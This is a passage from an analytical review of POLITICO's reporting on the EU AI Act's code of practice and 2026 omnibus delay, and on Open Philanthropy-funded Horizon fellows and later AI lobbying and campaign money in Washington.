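Mark Scott, the first-named author, was POLITICO's chief technology correspondent and also wrote *Digital Bridge*, its weekly newsletter on technology policy in Europe and the United States. Brown University's *Mark Scott* describes a fellowship in which he advised regulators and policymakers on access to social media data, and lists two of his newsletters that drew on the work. The fellowship gave Scott unusual expertise, but it also made him a participant in a debate he was covering. The Atlantic Council (2024), a think tank, announced in September that he had joined its staff. POLITICO has since expanded its European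 range with Technologie, a German Pro newsletter launched in February 2026.

### The code of practice, 2025

The AI Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2025. The code was due in early May, and the US government tried to change it before then.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported in late April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code in its current form. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. Haeck credited Bloomberg with the story, then obtained the full letter, which POLITICO made available to subscribers. He reported that the US Mission had also urged the Commission to "pause" implementation of the AI Act itself.

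Haeck's account is well supported. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a detailed US commentary that made the same request. Bertuzzi, by then at the regulatory news service MLex, added that Washington's fallback was to make the code more flexible and better at protecting trade secrets. POLITICO was second to report this story, but its subscribers could read the American objections in full, which is more useful to a lobbyist than a reporter's selection of quotes.

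POLITICO's predictions that summer were less accurate. In early July it reported that the Commission was considering delaying the code to the end of 2025. It also reported, citing an interview with EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules. These details come from Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), which does not say where POLITICO published them.

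The first prediction reflected what officials were saying. *EU delays AI code of practice rollout to end of 2025* (2025), from the Pakistani business publication Profit, attributes the same possible date to the Commission. But the final code arrived on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and in August the Commission published a list of companies that had signed it.

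The deadline for the other decision slipped. On 29 August Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, was still saying that a decision would come soon, the British trade body techUK reported in its *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025). Sioli said it would depend on progress with technical standards, which was also the condition in POLITICO's report. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had been much firmer in public, saying "There is no stop the clock," as quoted in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025). The Commission proposed a delay that November. The Virkkunen interview was therefore a better guide to the direction of policy than Regnier's statement, although its dates were wrong.

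### The AI omnibus, 2025–2026

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which would simplify parts of the Act and delay others. POLITICO's readers had some warning, because Haeck had reported on the free website that spring that a senior Commission official was open to a "targeted" amendment of the Act if other simplification was not enough.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 unless the EU changed the law before then. Parliament and the governments had already agreed on new dates, which were 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026). Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had expected three-way talks to begin in April and produce a text in May.

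The talks broke down in the early hours of 29 April. *EU legislators fail to agree on delay to AI Act*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, cites POLITICO Europe's report of the failure, again without naming a newsletter. The summary identifies exemptions for industrial AI as the main dispute. Some negotiators wanted to exempt products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery, from the AI Act's high-risk rules.

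Other reports support this account. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) confirmed that negotiators had given up after 12 hours, and techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026) named the same obstacle.

The eventual deal also depended on industrial AI. Negotiators reached it on 7 May after nine more hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The deal removed machinery from the AI Act's high-risk regime, but machinery makers will have AI-related duties under the EU's machinery rules. Medical devices and other regulated products stayed in the high-risk regime, with a mechanism for handling overlapping requirements, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) explains. Reuters noted that critics saw the deal as giving in to Big Tech. That criticism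 applies more to the delay than to the dispute that stopped the April talks, which was largely about industrial products.

Parliament approved the changes in mid-June, along with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of people (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), about five weeks before the old deadline.

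The Act's transparency duties, which cover AI-generated content, got a much shorter delay. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that new systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Both dates have passed, but the main high-risk rules will not apply for another year.

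## What did POLITICO report about AI safety money in Washington, and does it hold up?

In late 2023 POLITICO ran a series of news stories, separate from its newsletters, about a charitable funder that was paying for AI policy staff in Washington. Brendan Bordelon, the former US Morning Tech writer, wrote most of them.

The central article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, came out on 13 October 2023. In it, Bordelon claimed that a network of funded AI advisers exists, that it has turned policy towards long-term risks, and that this helps the leading AI companies. He documented the first claim thoroughly, but the evidence for the other two is much thinner.

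### Effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and Horizon

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. It began at Oxford University, and its early projects included buying mosquito nets, a cheap way to prevent deaths from malaria. Part of the movement now prioritizes reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds many of the movement's causes. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported more than $4 billion in gifts from the couple. AI safety, which it began funding in 2015, was only one of the causes it listed, along with malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals.

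The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match, and then work for the host for a year or two. Most earned a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot said that fellows and hosts chose the work themselves, and that it ranged from checking AI tools for fairness to running a government programme of free COVID tests.

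### The network and its money

Bordelon used Horizon's website, other documents and interviews to trace more than a dozen fellows. The three senators who led the work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on congressional committees and at think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort.

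Open Philanthropy also funded much of the outside expertise that Congress relied on. In 2023 it gave RAND, a large think tank, $5.5 million to study AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Spokespeople for both organizations told POLITICO that funders had no control over their research.

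Horizon's independence is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had to raise money from "a wide range of sources", and the publication named two other donors, including the Maurice Amado Foundation. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* suggest a narrower range. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, while the Amado Foundation's two grants totaled $25,000.

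Horizon and Open Philanthropy also denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. The document seems to show a preference for some applicants, but not a requirement that they hold certain beliefs.

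Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description goes too far, because the money came from a foundation, not the industry, though the foundation's main donor had invested in an AI company.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a better case. He suspected that paying through Horizon masked the connection to Open Philanthropy, and he wanted full disclosure. Horizon published its fellows' placements, but someone meeting a fellow in a senator's office would still have had to look up Horizon and then its donors.

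Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not serve particular policy goals and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He and Levine said that other organisations also pay for congressional fellows.

### Did the network change policy?

Bordelon's best evidence of influence is an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by eBay's founder. It contained a detailed licensing proposal, under which companies would need the government's permission to work on advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was not final.

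By that autumn Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had put licensing into a legislative framework. The timing suggests a link, but Blumenthal's office would not say whether its Horizon fellow was helping with the plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, so the senators may have got the idea from him, from Alstott or from someone else.

Most of the other evidence shows that the fellows had access. Photographs show at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". The offices that discussed their fellows' work mostly described it as supervised or limited, and Young's office said its fellow had little involvement in AI. Bordelon did not identify any provision that a fellow had written, so the headline's "took over Washington" is an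 exaggeration.

The strongest case for an effect on policy concerns the White House. That December, Bordelon reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to President Biden's executive order on AI. The order took effect, although Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Critics worried as much about what Congress would focus on as about any particular rule. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the long-term concerns "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey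 Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

Their disagreement depends on how scarce Congress's attention is. Congress has since passed no general AI law for either camp, but in 2025 it passed a law against publishing intimate deepfakes, which are a present harm. That is some evidence against crowding out, though nobody can know what Congress would have done without the funded advisers.

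### Do the leading AI companies benefit?

The ties were real. In 2016, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. One Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Another, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

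Levine said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that the official on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". These replies weaken the suggestion of personal profit, but people can favour a company run by friends or relatives without making money from it.

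The argument that safety rules help big companies depends on licensing. Raji said a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would instead burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller developers alone.

Both could be right about different competitors. If only the most expensive models require a licence, a start-up building a smaller model doesn't need one, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI faces another obstacle. Bordelon didn't report where the threshold lay or how hard a licence was to get, and readers would need both details to judge the proposal.

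The companies' behaviour does not fully fit the theory. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI supported licensing, but by early 2026 Axios was contrasting Altman's earlier support for broad regulation with the company's efforts to avoid it. That change would be odd if safety rules mainly protected OpenAI from competitors.

The concern still applies to Anthropic, whose personal ties to the funder's circle have grown closer. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025, according to a Wired article quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*.

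### The rest of the series

POLITICO first covered this subject in Britain. In September 2023, its European site published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, about effective altruism's influence on the British government's AI policy. A month later, Bordelon wrote that researchers linked to the movement "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. He made this claim in one sentence without supporting detail, so it adds little to the case about Washington.

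On 3 December, Bordelon (2023) reported on company funding in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a long-established science nonprofit, had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices and on the Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI.

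AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked, much as Open Philanthropy had said about Horizon. Stretton again saw a conflict of interest and compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The conflict is more direct than in Horizon's case, because the companies would have to obey the laws in question. The article appeared the same month POLITICO's owner announced its licensing deal with OpenAI, but Bordelon does not seem to have gone easy on the company.

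Bordelon also explained why senators accept such help. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has little money for permanent specialists. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, once had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill. He later founded TechCongress, a fellowship that has stopped taking corporate money. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day have enough of its own experts to make programmes like his unnecessary.

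The core of the 26 December story about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is well supported. Six House Science Committee leaders from both parties had criticised the agency in a letter over planned grants for AI safety research. A committee spokesperson said on the record that NIST had told staff it meant to fund two outside groups, with no sign of a competition. Bordelon's headline referred to a "tech-linked think tank", and two anonymous sources identified RAND as one of the recipients. The letter did not name the recipients, though a footnote cited a RAND report as research without peer review. NIST said it had made no decisions, so RAND's role was plausible but unconfirmed.

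The weakest piece is *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, from 30 December, which also circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Much of it is about what effective altruists are like, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous or whether a policy is sound. Sources called the movement a cult and talked about group houses and polyamory, and one thought members could be recognised by their use of three initials.

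The story has better material further down. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed staff to emphasise catastrophic risks so that it could win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats "long predated" the first grant. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, acknowledged that experts disagree about AI, but said that evidence on catastrophes is limited because they haven't happened yet, and that this is no reason to dismiss them.

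Bordelon's interviews also undercut his claim that the movement was "dominating" the debate. An advocate had just urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models, but Lieu was noncommittal and asked why the same groups rarely pushed for rules on facial recognition. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the movement's members "were having trouble getting through" to Washington.

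### How others responded

Effective altruists argued about the October article on their forum. In *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon fellowship and EA*, one commenter accused POLITICO of bad-faith coverage and of holding criticism of the movement to a lower standard than defence of it. Another thought it "very reasonable" to ask about the investments, board seats and marriage, but guessed that Horizon would look fairly ordinary compared with corporate lobbying.

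The complaint about standards is partly fair. Bordelon quoted Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND at length, so they had room to answer the accusations about money. But he relied mostly on Raji and Venkatasubramanian for whether the risks were real, and no researcher explained why advanced AI might be dangerous. Digital Future Daily's edition on the Bletchley summit had the same gap.

Other outlets told the story in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on a public website. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing", while TYT (2023), a progressive online show, praised POLITICO's "excellent reporting".

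Two years later Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, described the fellows as working in Democratic Senate offices, but two of the four senators Bordelon named are Republicans. Tani also reported that POLITICO's stories had bothered Open Philanthropy, which had since hired more political communications staff. Allies of people who want faster AI development had been trying to get the media to notice effective altruists' influence. Tani gave no evidence that these allies were behind Bordelon's article, and the main critics in the article were from a different group, people worried about AI's present harms.

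### Licensing and fellowships since 2023

Licensing never became law. In 2024 POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Lieu, by then co-chair of the House AI task force, said he would "need to know what is the threat" before legislating on advanced models. The supposed takeover of Washington had not lasted long. The bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 called for safety plans and audits from large developers instead of licensing.

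The fellowships have survived. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised Horizon's 2027 cohort and a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. TechCongress brought 16 fellows to Washington in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies in 2024 about their use of AI staff paid by outside groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

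Companies have other ways to reach the same offices. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies including Google and Nvidia, which were lobbying for preemption.

### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer money goes into elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

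One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, and then ran for Congress. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* put the network's spending against him at $444,352. *The Influence Machine*, a personal newsletter, cites federal filings for a figure of more than $4.4 million from one of the network's PACs. The advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and linked him to deportations. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers.

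On the other side, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, launched Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. With people and companies in the AI industry now funding both campaigns, it is harder to treat the industry as a single interest, as Stretton did in 2023.

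POLITICO did not give the two sides' money equal scrutiny in 2023. From October to December, Bordelon wrote four stories mainly about Open Philanthropy or people and groups connected to it, and one about company-funded fellows. The tone also differed, and nothing in the company story resembles the talk of cults and polyamory. In POLITICO's defence, it had covered technology companies' influence for years. In 2022, for example, Alex Thompson reported on jobs in the Biden administration that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, helped to fund. The 2024 story on IBM, Meta and their allies also partly corrected the imbalance.

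It is unclear whether POLITICO has examined Leading the Future and Public First as closely as it examined Horizon. Both groups deserve at least as much attention, since the reported spending against Bores alone exceeds what Open Philanthropy set aside for Horizon's first cohort.
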